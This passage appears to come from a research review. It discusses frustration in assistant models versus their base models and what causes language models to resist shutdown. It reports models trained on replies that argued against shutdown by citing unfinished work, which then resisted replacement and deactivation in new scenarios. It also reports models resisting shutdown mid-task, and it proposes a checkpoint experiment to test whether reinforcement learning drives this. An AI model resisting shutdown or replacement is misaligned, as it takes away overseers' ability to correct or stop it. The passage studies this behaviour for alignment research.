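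Soligo and colleagues studied self-reproach by comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the finished assistants made from them, using the same openings for each model to continue. From a neutral opening, 6 percent of the finished Gemma's continuations expressed high frustration, compared with 2 percent of its base model's. In Qwen and OLMo, an open model from another developer, assistant training reduced frustration. So something in Gemma's later training made the tendency stronger, but Soligo and colleagues say they can't tell which of the several training stages was responsible without access to the details.

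Training other than reinforcement learning can also lead models to resist shutdown. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to imitate example replies that argued against shutdown by citing unfinished work and lost context. Without any reinforcement learning, the models then gave self-preserving responses in new scenarios about replacement and deactivation. Text from the first phase of training could also contribute, since Tice and colleagues found that it affected models' choices about avoiding shutdown. A model's resistance to shutdown therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused it.

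Training that rewards finishing tasks remains a plausible explanation for the shutdown results, because it predicts that models will resist shutdown during a task but not afterwards, which is what Google DeepMind found. Researchers could test this directly by running the maths experiment on successive checkpoints from one stretch of reinforcement learning, like the o3 checkpoints used to study reasoning about graders. If resistance rose during training while compliance after the last problem stayed near 100 percent, that would be good evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens the drive to finish rather than a drive to survive. Giving the model an exit it could use at any time would show whether its tendency to leave faded over the same period.
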